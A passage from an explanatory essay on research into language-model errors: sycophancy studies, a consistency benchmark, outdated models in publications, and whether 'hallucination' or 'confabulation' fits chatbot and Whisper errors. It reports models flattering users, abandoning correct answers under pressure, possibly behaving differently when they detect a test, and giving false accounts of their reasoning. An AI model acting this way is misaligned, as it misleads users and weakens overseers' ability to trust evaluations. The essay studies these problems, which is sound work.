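It also does not show that invented references have become rare in published work. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. Nonexistent references rose sharply after researchers began using language models, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 in 2025 alone. Many of those papers must have used older models than those Queen and Zou found to be nearly free of the problem, and the total, like the count of court cases, depends on how many people use AI.

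Most of the findings that no longer hold concern tasks with a right answer that software can check. Developers can reward models for correct answers on these tasks, and step-by-step reasoning helps with many of them, as it did with the letters in DEEPSEEK. It is harder to check whether a review is good or a grade is fair. One exception to the pattern is that newer models reveal private details from meeting summaries less often, even though deciding what to reveal is partly a matter of judgement.

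A task with right answers can also remain difficult for newer models. Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, tested how well models decide which papers belong in a literature review. The score was a correlation between the models' decisions and the correct ones, with 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect screening. Seven older models averaged 0.347 and eight newer ones averaged 0.365.

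The 44 percent figure applies only to the findings Queen and Zou chose. Widely cited findings tend to be striking, and unusually large first results often shrink when the experiment is repeated, even if nothing has changed. Developers also read well-known papers and could train a model on examples similar to those in a published test. The model could then pass that test but still fail a less familiar version.

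### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested several forms of it in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). In one experiment, they asked models factual questions and then challenged the answers. Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of the questions. In another, they asked models to comment on a text, and the comments were more positive if the user claimed to like it.

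Sharma and colleagues trace part of language models' tendency to agree with users to training on human preferences. Raters sometimes preferred a well-written reply that agreed with the user over a correct one, and the models that developers train to predict ratings sometimes scored such replies higher too. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the update had made the model excessively flattering. The company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback from users.

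The most prominent study of the consequences is *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Myra Cheng and colleagues published in Science in 2026. They compared 11 models' replies to requests for personal advice with human judgements, and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. Some of the requests were posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The team chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases.

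Voters on one forum can misjudge right and wrong, and the team had selected posts where the voters sided against the poster, so the models could only match the voters or be more lenient. Even so, a model with sound judgement would be unlikely to side with half of these posters. The models also endorsed many actions that involved deception or harm to others.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with about 2,400 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that was more willing to disagree. Those who talked to the sycophantic one came away more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. The experiments measured intentions after a short conversation, so they don't show whether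 fewer people went on to apologise. They suggest that a company that trains its models on users' ratings will reward sycophancy.

The 11 models dated from 2024 and 2025, so the exact percentages may be out of date, but Queen and Zou's results suggest that the problem itself persists. Six of the 11 findings they tested on sycophancy and deception no longer held, including the one about abandoning correct answers when challenged. However, the tendency to match praise to the user's preference was stronger than in the original study. Training on questions with checkable answers could explain the first change, since it penalises a model for giving up a right answer. It does not penalise flattering comments on a poem.

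Experiments on sycophancy often count how many answers a model changes after the user objects. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, show that this "flip rate" mixes several behaviours. They gave 11 recent models 240 short moral stories and asked whether the narrator's action was wrong. Software then replayed each question and answer, added one line from the user and asked for the verdict again. A control version left the line out. The control is needed because some models change their answers without any objection. In some arithmetic tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26 percent of its answers this way.

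In some versions the user's line stated the opposite opinion, and in others it challenged the answer without offering an alternative. The table shows the effect of one line of each kind, after subtracting the changes in the control.

| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | +38.1 points | +4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 points | +4.0 points |
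| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 points | +21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 points | +15.2 points |

GPT-5-mini is the most sycophantic of the four by the first measure, and Haiku by the second. Across the main panel of ten models, the rankings under the two kinds of pressure had an average correlation of −0.01, so one is useless for predicting the other. Rankings were similar across different wordings of the same kind of pressure, with average correlations of 0.82 and 0.88.

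The size of the effect also depends on the choice of stories. Huang and Zhang first asked each model about every story 21 times. An opposing opinion raised Sonnet 5's flip rate by 17.5 points on stories where it had given the same verdict all 21 times, and by 91.7 points on ten stories where its verdicts had been divided. The overall increase would therefore be about 25 points if a tenth of the stories in a test had divided verdicts, and about 55 points if half did.

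The moral stories have no answer key, so a changed verdict might reflect reasonable reconsideration. Huang and Zhang therefore added arithmetic problems. Under pressure, one model reworked the problem and corrected its mistakes, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. A flip rate does not distinguish between these behaviours. The second model's behaviour also shows that caving to challenges, though less common on average than before, has not disappeared. Asking a model why it changed its answer would not establish whether it had reconsidered or caved, because models' accounts of their own reasoning can be false.

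### Right once and right every time

A test can also focus mainly on repetition. On 24 November 2026 Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 elementary questions in text and images. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. In one question, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

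*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) groups its questions into families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). The exam measures whether a model can get a family right given several tries, and whether it does so consistently across repeated tries and all the variants.

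The second requirement is much harder to meet. If a model has a 97 percent chance of answering any question correctly, and its errors are independent, it will get all 16 answers right, over four tries at each of four variants, only 61 percent of the time (0.97¹⁶). The top five of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, and all five scored 100 percent when several tries were allowed. On consistency they averaged 85.8 percent, well above 61 percent, which suggests that their errors cluster in a few difficult families. For the weakest model, the gap between the two scores was 80.1 points.

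Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent model, at 92.4 percent, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon. He concludes that the best model still gets roughly one in thirteen easy questions wrong. But the score counts whole families of question variants, and a model can fail a family by getting a single variant wrong, so the share of individual answers that are wrong is much smaller than one in thirteen.

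The exam consists of easy questions known to cause models trouble, so its scores also don't measure how models do on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues started from failures that people had shared on social media. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries and reviewers found such a failure absurd.

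Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text. This fits GPT-4o's trouble counting fingers. If a model misreads the picture at the start, further reasoning is unlikely to help.

### Wording, familiar tests and role-play

Experimenters can easily mistake a reaction to the wording of a question for something more general. Huang and Zhang asked some of their moral questions in two forms, whether the action was wrong and whether it was acceptable. A consistent model should answer "yes" to exactly one of them. Under pressure, the models shifted towards "no" on both. A researcher who had used only one form would have mistaken the whole shift for a change in moral opinion, when part of it was a preference for the word "no".

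The order of the material also affects a model's answers. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, cites an experiment in which GPT-3.5's accuracy could fall by more than 20 percent when the answer was moved within the supplied documents. It also cites evidence that models used as graders can favour whichever answer comes first. Experimenters can deal with these effects by running every order and averaging the results, but they have to plan for this. *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research* (2024), which assessed more than 2,000 papers from 2020 to 2024, found growing use of models as graders and a rise in claims about models' reasoning abilities unsupported by human evaluation.

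Another problem is that a model may have been trained on the test questions. According to the engineers' overview, GPT-4o and several DeepSeek models did much worse on programming puzzles published after their training data ended or after their release. Their training data probably included some of the older puzzles, or solutions to them. In psychological experiments, too, a model trained on text about the Linda problem may reproduce the common mistake or the correction, depending on which it learned, without weighing any probabilities. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions for their exam and published only about a fifth of them.

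A model can also answer in character. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing a part set up by its training and the conversation so far. If an experimenter writes a scene about a computer about to be switched off, the model can draw on a great deal of science fiction, and its reply may reveal more about the genre than about how the model would act elsewhere. The same doubt applies to clinical questionnaires given to models.

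A model may also detect that an experiment is a test. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. A model that can detect a test might behave differently in one, so good behaviour in an experiment is weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use. One remedy is to make the experiment resemble ordinary use, as Cheng and colleagues did by starting from real requests for advice.

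### Results on old models

Even a well-designed experiment may describe a model that few people still use. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models, published between 2023 and November 2026. The newest identifiable model in each had a median age of 474 days. Among the 2026 publications for which she could identify a successor to that model, 97 percent appeared after the successor's release, compared with 69 percent in 2023.

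Slow journals are only part of the reason that articles cover outdated models. The newest model in a manuscript was already a median of 299 days old when the journal received it, and the article took another 137 days to appear. Of the articles that a newer model had overtaken by publication, about 81 percent had already been overtaken when they reached the journal. In preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for review, the newest model had a median age of 218 days.

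Much of Gabashvili's sample comes from reviews of medical research, and she found most of the recent publications in a different way from the earlier ones, so the change over time is less certain than the overall delay. A finding also doesn't become false when a newer model is released. But journal articles in the sample appeared when their newest model was typically almost 17 months old, and Queen and Zou count their 15 months from publication, so some findings will have faded before they appeared in a journal.

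The main danger is in the conclusions people draw. Turner cites an April 2026 PLOS One article as an example. It reported that doctoral students consistently outperform "generative AI" on certain exam questions, but it tested only GPT-4o, a model from May 2024.

A University of Arizona study published in Scientific Reports in 2026 tested how seven models responded to repeated false statements and to argument, according to University of Arizona News' *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same falsehood. Marvin Slepian, the senior author, says the work took three years and that "there's still the same unfixed characteristics". But the newest model tested, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025, so the study can't show which problems remain in current models. It also ranked DeepSeek-R1 as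 the easiest to persuade, mostly because the model gave sarcastic answers that the team couldn't reliably interpret.

The best check on an old result is to repeat it on new models, as Queen and Zou did. Repeating it on the original model is often impossible. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) lists the 15 models named in one evaluation project, and by 17 August 2026 the online services no longer offered ten of them. Some, such as Google's Gemma 3, have published weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can still run them. When a company withdraws a closed model, outsiders can no longer find out whether an earlier result was due to the model, the wording or chance.

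## The analogy with hallucination

Most of the errors described so far are usually called "hallucinations". In people, a hallucination is a perception without a matching stimulus, such as hearing a voice in an empty room. Anyone who uses the word for a chatbot's wrong answer is drawing an analogy, even if they don't intend to.

### How to test an analogy

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson described the parts of a metaphor in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980). The source is the familiar thing, the target is the thing described, and a mapping matches parts of one to parts of the other. For example, when the source is a machine and the target is the mind, the machine's working order maps to a person's ability to think, which is why people understand "I'm a little rusty today".

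In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) name three ways a metaphor can fail. The source and target can be too different, as when calling snakes big worms leaves out that some snakes can kill. There may be no workable mapping between them, as with "mathematics is poetry", since nobody has shown convincingly what in a poem corresponds to what in a proof. The source can also be unclear, as with "life is hell", because religions disagree about hell and most people know more about life than about hell.

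Every analogy compares things that differ in some ways, so a test of an analogy also has to say which differences matter. In 1983 the psychologist Dedre Gentner argued that shared relations matter more than shared surface features. Comparing an atom to the solar system works because in both, small bodies go around a heavier one that attracts them, even though the nucleus, unlike the sun, is neither hot nor yellow. By this standard, a chatbot's lack of sense organs matters less than whether its errors are related to its input in the way that hallucinations are related to the senses.

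If two kinds of failure arise in similar ways, knowing about one should help predict when the other occurs and what reduces it, which also gives a practical test of the analogy.

### How the word reached chatbots

Computer scientists have adopted "hallucination" several times, with different meanings. The oldest use that Pearson's *Why “Hallucination”?* (2024) discusses is in Tait's *Automatic summarising of English texts*, a 1982 Cambridge dissertation. Tait was criticising FRUMP, an earlier program that searched texts for events that matched its templates. Such a program might find an earthquake in a story about a death that shook the world, an error Tait called the "hallucination of matches". He also complained that the program gave no sign of having had difficulty, and thought it would probably be better for it to produce nothing and indicate that it could not process the text.

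The word had a different meaning in image processing. Mjolsness (1986), in *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, wanted a network that would clean up fingerprints, in which sweat pores leave false gaps in the ridges. He first designed a network to turn random input into clean, fingerprint-like stripes, and called this deliberate step "hallucination". He then tried to modify the network so that a real, noisy print would produce the nearest clean pattern.

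Hallucination was also deliberate in the technique that Baker and Kanade developed for surveillance pictures in *Hallucinating Faces* (1999). Their program learned from photographs what the fine detail of a face usually looks like, and added such detail to blurred faces. In the conference version, Baker and Kanade (2000) enlarged pictures of 12 by 16 pixels to 96 by 128, or 64 times as many pixels. Eyebrows and lips appeared although the original pictures contained hardly any evidence of them. Baker and Kanade acknowledge that the process adds no new information, yet they expect that a person asked whether they had seen the face before would be much more confident after looking at the larger picture. They count this as an advantage, but it is also dangerous for a witness to become more confident without new information.

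In May 2015 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy used the word for text. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Karpathy, 2015) describes a small network he trained on Wikipedia to write one character at a time. Its output included a Yahoo web address that didn't exist, and he remarked that the model "just hallucinated it". The network had continued its own text with something that looked like a web address, and had no blurred picture or source document to misread.

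In 2018 Katherine Lee and colleagues at Google used "hallucination" to describe machine translation output that had nothing to do with the source sentence. ChatGPT then made the term familiar to the public. In 2023 both the Cambridge Dictionary and Dictionary.com chose "hallucinate" as their word of the year, and Cambridge added a definition for when AI produces false information.

Some critics, including the writer Naomi Klein, suspected the industry of choosing a word that makes its products seem more mysterious and human. Pearson shares their dislike of the word but points out that researchers were using it decades before companies had chatbots to sell. This history doesn't explain why companies have kept it. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 uses the term even though a footnote acknowledges that it may suggest human qualities and give people a wrong idea of how the model learns.

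Pearson would prefer to revive the older sense from image processing, in which everything the system adds is a hallucination, whether right or wrong. This sense is more accurate, because a language model produces true and false sentences by the same process. But people would then need another word for the false sentences, since the "hallucination rate" would be 100 percent by definition and there would be no point in measuring it.

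### The psychiatrists' objections

Two articles in psychiatric journals rejected the term in 2023. In "False Responses From Artificial Intelligence Models Are Not Hallucinations", Søren Dinesen Østergaard and Kristoffer Nielbo considered the metaphor imprecise, because these models have no senses, and "highly stigmatizing". Robin Emsley, a psychiatrist who had received false references from ChatGPT, preferred to call them "fabrications and falsifications".

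Pantsar and Fabry argue that the hallucination metaphor fails in three ways. Hallucinations are conscious experiences, and there is no evidence that chatbots have any. Hallucinations are perceptual, whereas a chatbot's answer is language production, which psychologists class as action. And beyond a basic definition, researchers disagree about what hallucinations are and what causes them.

The argument from consciousness would also rule out useful metaphors. Šekrst (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, likewise notes that the models' errors correspond to no known experience, but a metaphor doesn't need that kind of match. A computer virus isn't alive, but people who hear the name correctly expect it to copy itself and to spread more slowly when infected machines are isolated. Pantsar and Fabry's example of how metaphors work, the comparison of the mind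 to a machine, also joins something conscious to something that isn't. Disagreement among researchers doesn't rule out the term either, because its basic definition is clear enough to apply.

The distinction between perceiving and producing is much harder to answer. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, the question was clear, and the model evidently processed it correctly, since all three of its answers were dates. The model lacked a stored fact, which no clearer version of the question would have supplied. Looking for a faulty signal and improving it, as the analogy would suggest, would therefore not have helped.

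Apart from its accuracy, the term "hallucination" raises the objection that it may stigmatize patients. Many people associate hallucinations with schizophrenia, and patients already face the assumption that what they say is unreliable. Newspapers may strengthen that assumption if they use the same word every day for the output of an unreliable machine. They may also reinforce the idea that hallucinations always indicate illness, although healthy people commonly have them too, for instance after a bereavement. These harms are plausible, but only experiments on readers could show whether they occur.

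Replacing "hallucination" also has drawbacks. "Fabrication" and "falsification" are standard names for scientific misconduct, so Emsley's terms could suggest an intention to deceive. "False response", from the title of the other article, avoids both problems, but it doesn't distinguish an invented reference from a common misconception.

### Words that nobody spoke

The argument about perception is much weaker for a program that takes in a signal. Whisper, which OpenAI released in September 2022, turns recorded speech into text. One part of its network converts the sound into numbers. Another, the decoder, uses those numbers and the words it has already written to produce the transcript token by token, as a language model does. Whisper is still the default choice for open speech recognition, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), and it is accurate on clear speech. The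 large-v3 version had a character error rate of 7.5 percent in the typical language of the 58 tested in that paper.

In April and May 2023, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe 13,140 short interview recordings for *Careless Whisper* (2024). The 437 speakers included many with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. In 1.4 percent of the transcripts, Whisper added phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. For example, one person said "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper transcribed this as "Take the bread and add butter", then added an instruction about softened butter in a mixing bowl. When it transcribed the same recording a month later, it added an instruction about egg wash.

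Writing "take" for "pick" is an ordinary mishearing, but no sound in the recording corresponds to the mixing bowl. Psychiatrists similarly distinguish an illusion, which distorts a real stimulus, from a hallucination, which occurs without one.

Some of the additions could do serious harm in a medical or court record. Koenecke and colleagues classed 19 percent of the affected transcripts as containing violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13 percent as containing invented names, relationships or health conditions, and 8 percent as containing false signs of authority, such as thanks to viewers or a web address. Some transcripts fell into more than one category, and 38 percent fell into at least one. In one case, a speaker describing a picture story said only that a boy was going to take an umbrella, and the transcript added a mention of him killing people.

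The true rate on these recordings was probably higher than 1.4 percent, because Koenecke and colleagues checked by hand only the passages that differed between two runs. Like semantic entropy, this method misses hallucinations that the model repeats from run to run, and Whisper often repeats them. Barański and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, compiled a list of Whisper's recurring hallucinations, which they call a "Bag of Hallucinations", and used it to filter transcripts.

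Whisper added words more often when a recording contained long stretches without a voice. This put people with aphasia at a disadvantage, because they tend to pause more. Later studies have isolated the effect by using recordings with no speech at all, for which the correct transcript is empty and any text is an error. Barański and colleagues found that large-v3 wrote something for 40.3 percent of such recordings, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) gives higher rates, which vary with the collection:

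| Recordings without speech | Whisper small | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| MUSAN (noise) | 79.2% | 63.1% |
| FSD50K (everyday sounds) | 81.9% | 75.0% |
| WHAM! | 66.9% | 92.0% |
| UrbanSound8K (street sounds) | 67.0% | 95.2% |

The larger model did better on two collections and much worse on the other two. These figures can't be compared with the 1.4 percent, because all of Koenecke and colleagues' recordings contained speech.

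Whisper's software checks for silence, but text generated during silence can easily pass the check. The network estimates the probability that a stretch of sound contains no speech. By default, the software discards the text only if that probability is above 0.6 and the average log probability of the tokens is below −1, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 37 percent. A stock phrase with high token probabilities therefore stays in the transcript even when the network has detected silence.

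Word error rate, the usual measure of transcription, also hides the problem. It is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If a transcript of a 1,000-word interview is perfect except for one invented eight-word sentence, "She has stopped taking her blood pressure tablets", the error rate is 0.8 percent, which looks excellent. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, therefore recommend reporting hallucinations separately. They compared six commercial services, using transcripts from October 2023, and found that all had word error rates 6 to 10 percentage points higher for people with aphasia.

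A low rate per recording can also mean a high rate per conversation. In *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024), 4 of 16 transcripts of whole conversations contained invented sentences. In one, a woman was talking about her mother's death, and the transcript had her mention "my wife, whom I loved so much". Another ended with a credit for subtitles. Whisper was trained on internet recordings and their accompanying text, so such credits, like the thanks to viewers, probably come from online videos.

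### The comparison with hearing voices

In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, psychosis researchers de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) compare Whisper's errors with auditory verbal hallucinations (hearing voices). They agree that text models don't hallucinate and think "confabulation" better describes those models' errors, but they find the hallucination analogy more fitting for speech recognition.

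De Boer and colleagues find four similarities. The voices people hear are often threatening or abusive, and some of Whisper's additions are violent. Voices tend to repeat the same words and themes, and Whisper sometimes gets stuck repeating a phrase. Bilingual people may hear voices in either language, and Whisper occasionally writes in another language when the user has specified English. Finally, both the voices and Whisper's additions become more likely when the signal is poor. In a study of adults with hearing impairment, each decibel of hearing loss multiplied the odds of auditory hallucinations by 1.02. If the effect is constant, a loss of 30 decibels raises the odds by about 80 percent.

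The first two similarities are weak evidence for the analogy. De Boer and colleagues present the 38 percent of transcripts counted as harmful as if they all involved violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes. In Koenecke and colleagues' count, those three make up only 19 percent, and much of the rest, such as "Thank you for watching!", is nothing like an abusive voice. Repetition isn't specific to hearing either. When Karpathy set the temperature of his text network close to zero, it wrote "the same thing that was a startup" over and over, although it had no sound to misinterpret. Loops of this kind come from predicting the next piece of text from the previous ones.

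The similarity in how people and Whisper respond to weak signals is more important, because it concerns how errors depend on the input. But de Boer and colleagues say that only the behaviour is similar and that the mechanisms differ fundamentally. According to one prominent theory, people hear voices when the brain fails to mark their inner speech as their own, so that it seems to come from outside, but Whisper has no inner speech. A person also experiences the voice, interprets it and may be frightened by it, while the violent language in Whisper's transcripts comes from patterns in its training data.

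They hope that psychiatric treatment will suggest ways to improve AI systems. In cognitive behavioural therapy, for example, patients who hear a voice learn to ask whether other people hear it too, which resembles using one model to check another's output. But their examples of such methods, including semantic entropy and answering from retrieved documents, came from machine learning research rather than psychiatry.

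De Boer and colleagues also liken dopamine's effect to temperature, while stressing that the likeness is only functional. Drugs that block dopamine can reduce hallucinated voices, but lowering Whisper's temperature can't remove a stock phrase that the network already favours. The comparison would therefore be a poor guide to fixing Whisper.

### Expectation against evidence

De Boer and colleagues use predictive processing, a family of theories about the brain associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, to explain the shared weakness. On this view, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects the predictions when they don't match. Perception is a compromise between the predictions and the input, weighted by how reliable each seems.

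Suppose you are in the shower, expecting a call, and you think there is an 80 percent chance that your phone is ringing, or odds of 4 to 1. You hear mostly water, which is twice as likely if the phone is silent as if it is ringing, so the odds halve to 2 to 1. Although the evidence favors silence, the probability of ringing is still 67 percent, and you may well "hear" the phone. When you turn off the water, the quiet is 100 times as likely if the phone is silent as if it is ringing. This takes the original odds from 4 to 1 down to 4 to 100, and the probability to about 4 percent.

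The false ringing requires both a strong expectation and a weak signal. If you had thought the phone had only a 20 percent chance of ringing, the sound of the water would have reduced it to 11 percent. According to the theory, hallucinations occur when the brain gives its expectations too much weight compared with the evidence. Ordinary perception works the same way but with better correction, which is why the neuroscientist Anil Seth calls it a "controlled hallucination".

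Some experiments support this account. In 2017 Albert Powers, Christoph Mathys and Philip Corlett repeatedly showed people a checkerboard pattern while playing a faint tone, then sometimes showed the pattern alone. Participants often reported hearing the tone anyway, and those who heard voices in daily life reported it more often. Other evidence suggests the opposite. Most people see the inside of a hollow mask as a normal face, because they expect faces to bulge outwards, but people with schizophrenia are less likely to do so, as if their expectations were too weak. Researchers still disagree about how hallucination works in people, which gives some support to Pantsar and Fabry's complaint that the analogy's source is unclear.

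### Where the analogy fits

The closest match is the program for which Baker and Kanade used the word. It looks for the sharp picture with the highest probability given the blurred one, using Bayes' rule:

P(sharp picture | blurred picture) ∝ P(blurred picture | sharp picture) × P(sharp picture)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right measures how well a sharp picture agrees with the evidence. The second is the expectation, which the program learned from photographs of faces. That training helps explain why, on miscellaneous pictures, mostly outdoor scenes, the program did worse than a standard enlargement method that assumes nothing about faces. Medical image reconstruction carries the same risk, because a prior fills in whatever the scanner didn't measure.

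The analogy fits Whisper less closely because, as De Boer and colleagues note, Whisper doesn't carry out this calculation. Older speech recognisers had one model for sounds and another for sequences of words, and engineers could adjust the balance between them. In Whisper, a single network learns both together, so it has no separate expectation whose weight anyone could measure or reduce.

However, there is some evidence that expectations from text are involved. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports disabling the decoder's self-attention heads one at a time. These heads relate the next word to the words already written, not to the sound. Three of the 20 heads accounted for more than three-quarters of the text that large-v3 produced for street sounds.

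The analogy correctly predicts that long pauses will cause trouble, but it doesn't so readily predict what happens with loud noises. The recordings in UrbanSound8K include sirens, drilling and barking dogs. The sound of a siren is strong evidence that a siren is present, and someone who weighed that evidence properly would not hear a sentence in it. Yet large-v3 produced text for 95 percent of the recordings.

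A defender of the analogy could reply that Whisper's training made it assign a very low probability to an empty transcript before it processes any audio. If the starting odds are 10,000 to 1 in favour of words, evidence of 100 to 1 against them still leaves odds of 100 to 1 in favour. This is coherent, but someone who can choose the starting odds after seeing the errors can explain almost any error rate.

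*Calm-Whisper* trained the three heads further on recordings without speech. This cut the errors on such recordings by more than 80 percent and hardly affected the transcription of real speech. In terms of predictive processing, the extra training corrected the model's expectation. An engineer could have found the same remedy without psychiatry, by noticing that the model had seen too few examples of silence.

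Models that describe pictures fit the analogy well because they too take in a signal. If a photograph shows a table but no chair, the caption may still mention a chair because the model's expectation of what such scenes contain outweighs what the image shows. This can happen even when the picture is clear. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), An Vo and colleagues showed models altered versions of familiar things, such as an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe, and asked them to count the altered features. The models tended to give the usual number and counted correctly only about 17 percent of the time.

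An image generator working from a written prompt has no scene to misperceive. It starts from pure noise and produces a picture, much as Mjolsness's network produced stripes. His sense of "hallucination" therefore applies to every picture it makes, whether or not a viaduct in it has the right number of tracks.

The analogy fits chatbots that answer from memory worst, although they made the word "hallucination" famous. Their input is usually clear, but they lack knowledge. Summaries are an intermediate case, because the model has a source that its output can contradict. If an article reports that a company missed its forecasts and the model writes that the company exceeded them, it has contradicted its source. But the article is not a faint signal, so the analogy gives no reason to expect the mistake.

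A chatbot that searches the web can get something more like a faint signal. In Fan and colleagues' HalluHard test, the models often couldn't open the papers they cited, so they had only a title and perhaps a short excerpt. They may have filled in the rest with what such papers usually contain. Giving them the full text would be like turning off the shower.

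## The analogy with confabulation

Many critics of the term "hallucination", including De Boer and colleagues, prefer to call a chatbot's invented answers confabulations. In people, a confabulation is a false memory or explanation that someone gives sincerely.

### False memories and invented reasons

A well-known cause of confabulation is Korsakoff's syndrome, brain damage caused by a severe lack of vitamin B1, usually after years of heavy drinking. Patients can talk fluently but form few new memories. If you ask a man who has been in hospital for weeks what he did yesterday, he may describe a day at the office, which may be a real memory from twenty years ago. Strokes, head injuries and dementia can also cause confabulation.

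*"Confabulating" instead of "hallucinating" in ChatGPT and generative AI errors?* distinguishes confabulation from amnesia, in which people lose memories without filling the gaps, and from delusions, which are false beliefs about the world. Many people with amnesia say they don't remember, so most theories of confabulation involve a second fault besides memory loss, in the process that checks memories. The neurologist Armin Schnider, for example, argues that a healthy brain quickly suppresses memories irrelevant to the present, and that this filter fails in some patients.

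Healthy people also invent explanations, especially of their own choices. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40 percent of shoppers chose the one on the far right and 12 percent the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, almost everyone denied it.

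In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive. The experimenter then secretly swapped the photographs, handed over the rejected one and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most 26 percent of the swaps. Some justified the choice with details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this "choice blindness".

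Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux reported a similar case in the 1970s, in a patient whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of his brain to treat epilepsy. The researchers showed a chicken's claw to the left half, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. His left hand, which the right half controls, picked a picture of a shovel. When they asked him why, he said you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

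### The case for the word

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that "confabulation" describes language models better than "hallucination" does because it doesn't imply that the models perceive anything. They define confabulation as producing incorrect details that "are not recognized as such", under the influence of existing knowledge, expectations and context. They concede that the word is less familiar and less evocative than "hallucination".

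They also compare language models to the left half of the brain when damage to the right half leaves it unchecked. The left half then tends to focus on detail and order and to judge itself too favourably. A person who reviews a model's output would serve as the missing right half. The split-brain patient illustrates this comparison well, but the anatomy doesn't hold for confabulation in general, since Korsakoff's syndrome damages structures deep in both halves. The advice to have people check the output doesn't depend on the anatomy either.

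A model at temperature zero still invents answers when it lacks a fact, so the randomness in how models produce text can't be the main cause of false details, though Smith and colleagues attribute them to it.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, argues that people and networks both reconstruct an event or text from the strengths of many connections rather than retrieving a stored copy, so the result can include plausible but false details. One of his examples is John Dean, President Nixon's lawyer, who testified about White House meetings in 1973 without knowing that tapes of them existed. When the psychologist Ulric Neisser compared the testimony with the tapes, he found that Dean was wrong about many conversations but right about the cover-up.

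Hinton's account also suits invented references, which the theory of once-seen facts doesn't explain well.

### Memory, belief and checking

Pantsar and Fabry reject this metaphor too. They object first that researchers don't agree on what confabulation is. The philosopher William Hirstein distinguishes three concepts of it, based on memory, language and knowledge. AI researchers have added to the confusion. In their work on semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues use the word only for wrong answers that vary between samples. But writers can avoid this problem by stating which meaning they intend.

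Their second objection is that confabulation based on memory involves seeming to remember an event from one's own past, and a chatbot has no such past. Some clinical evidence supports them. In 2009 Gianfranco Dalla Barba and Caroline Decaix described LM, a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome who would give an answer when asked about 13 March 1985, where most people say they don't know. LM admitted not knowing obscure general facts, whereas chatbots mostly invent facts. But other patients do confabulate about general knowledge, so the difference isn't decisive.

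Finally, Pantsar and Fabry point out that people confabulate partly to make sense of themselves and their experiences, and that there is no evidence that chatbots do this.

The best reply is to compare models with the shoppers, who showed a milder form of confabulation, rather than with patients. The shoppers had no memory loss or brain damage. They made a claim without good grounds and had no sign that they were doing so. That description also fits a model that produces a birthday it never learned, and it doesn't require the model to have a personal past or a need for meaning.

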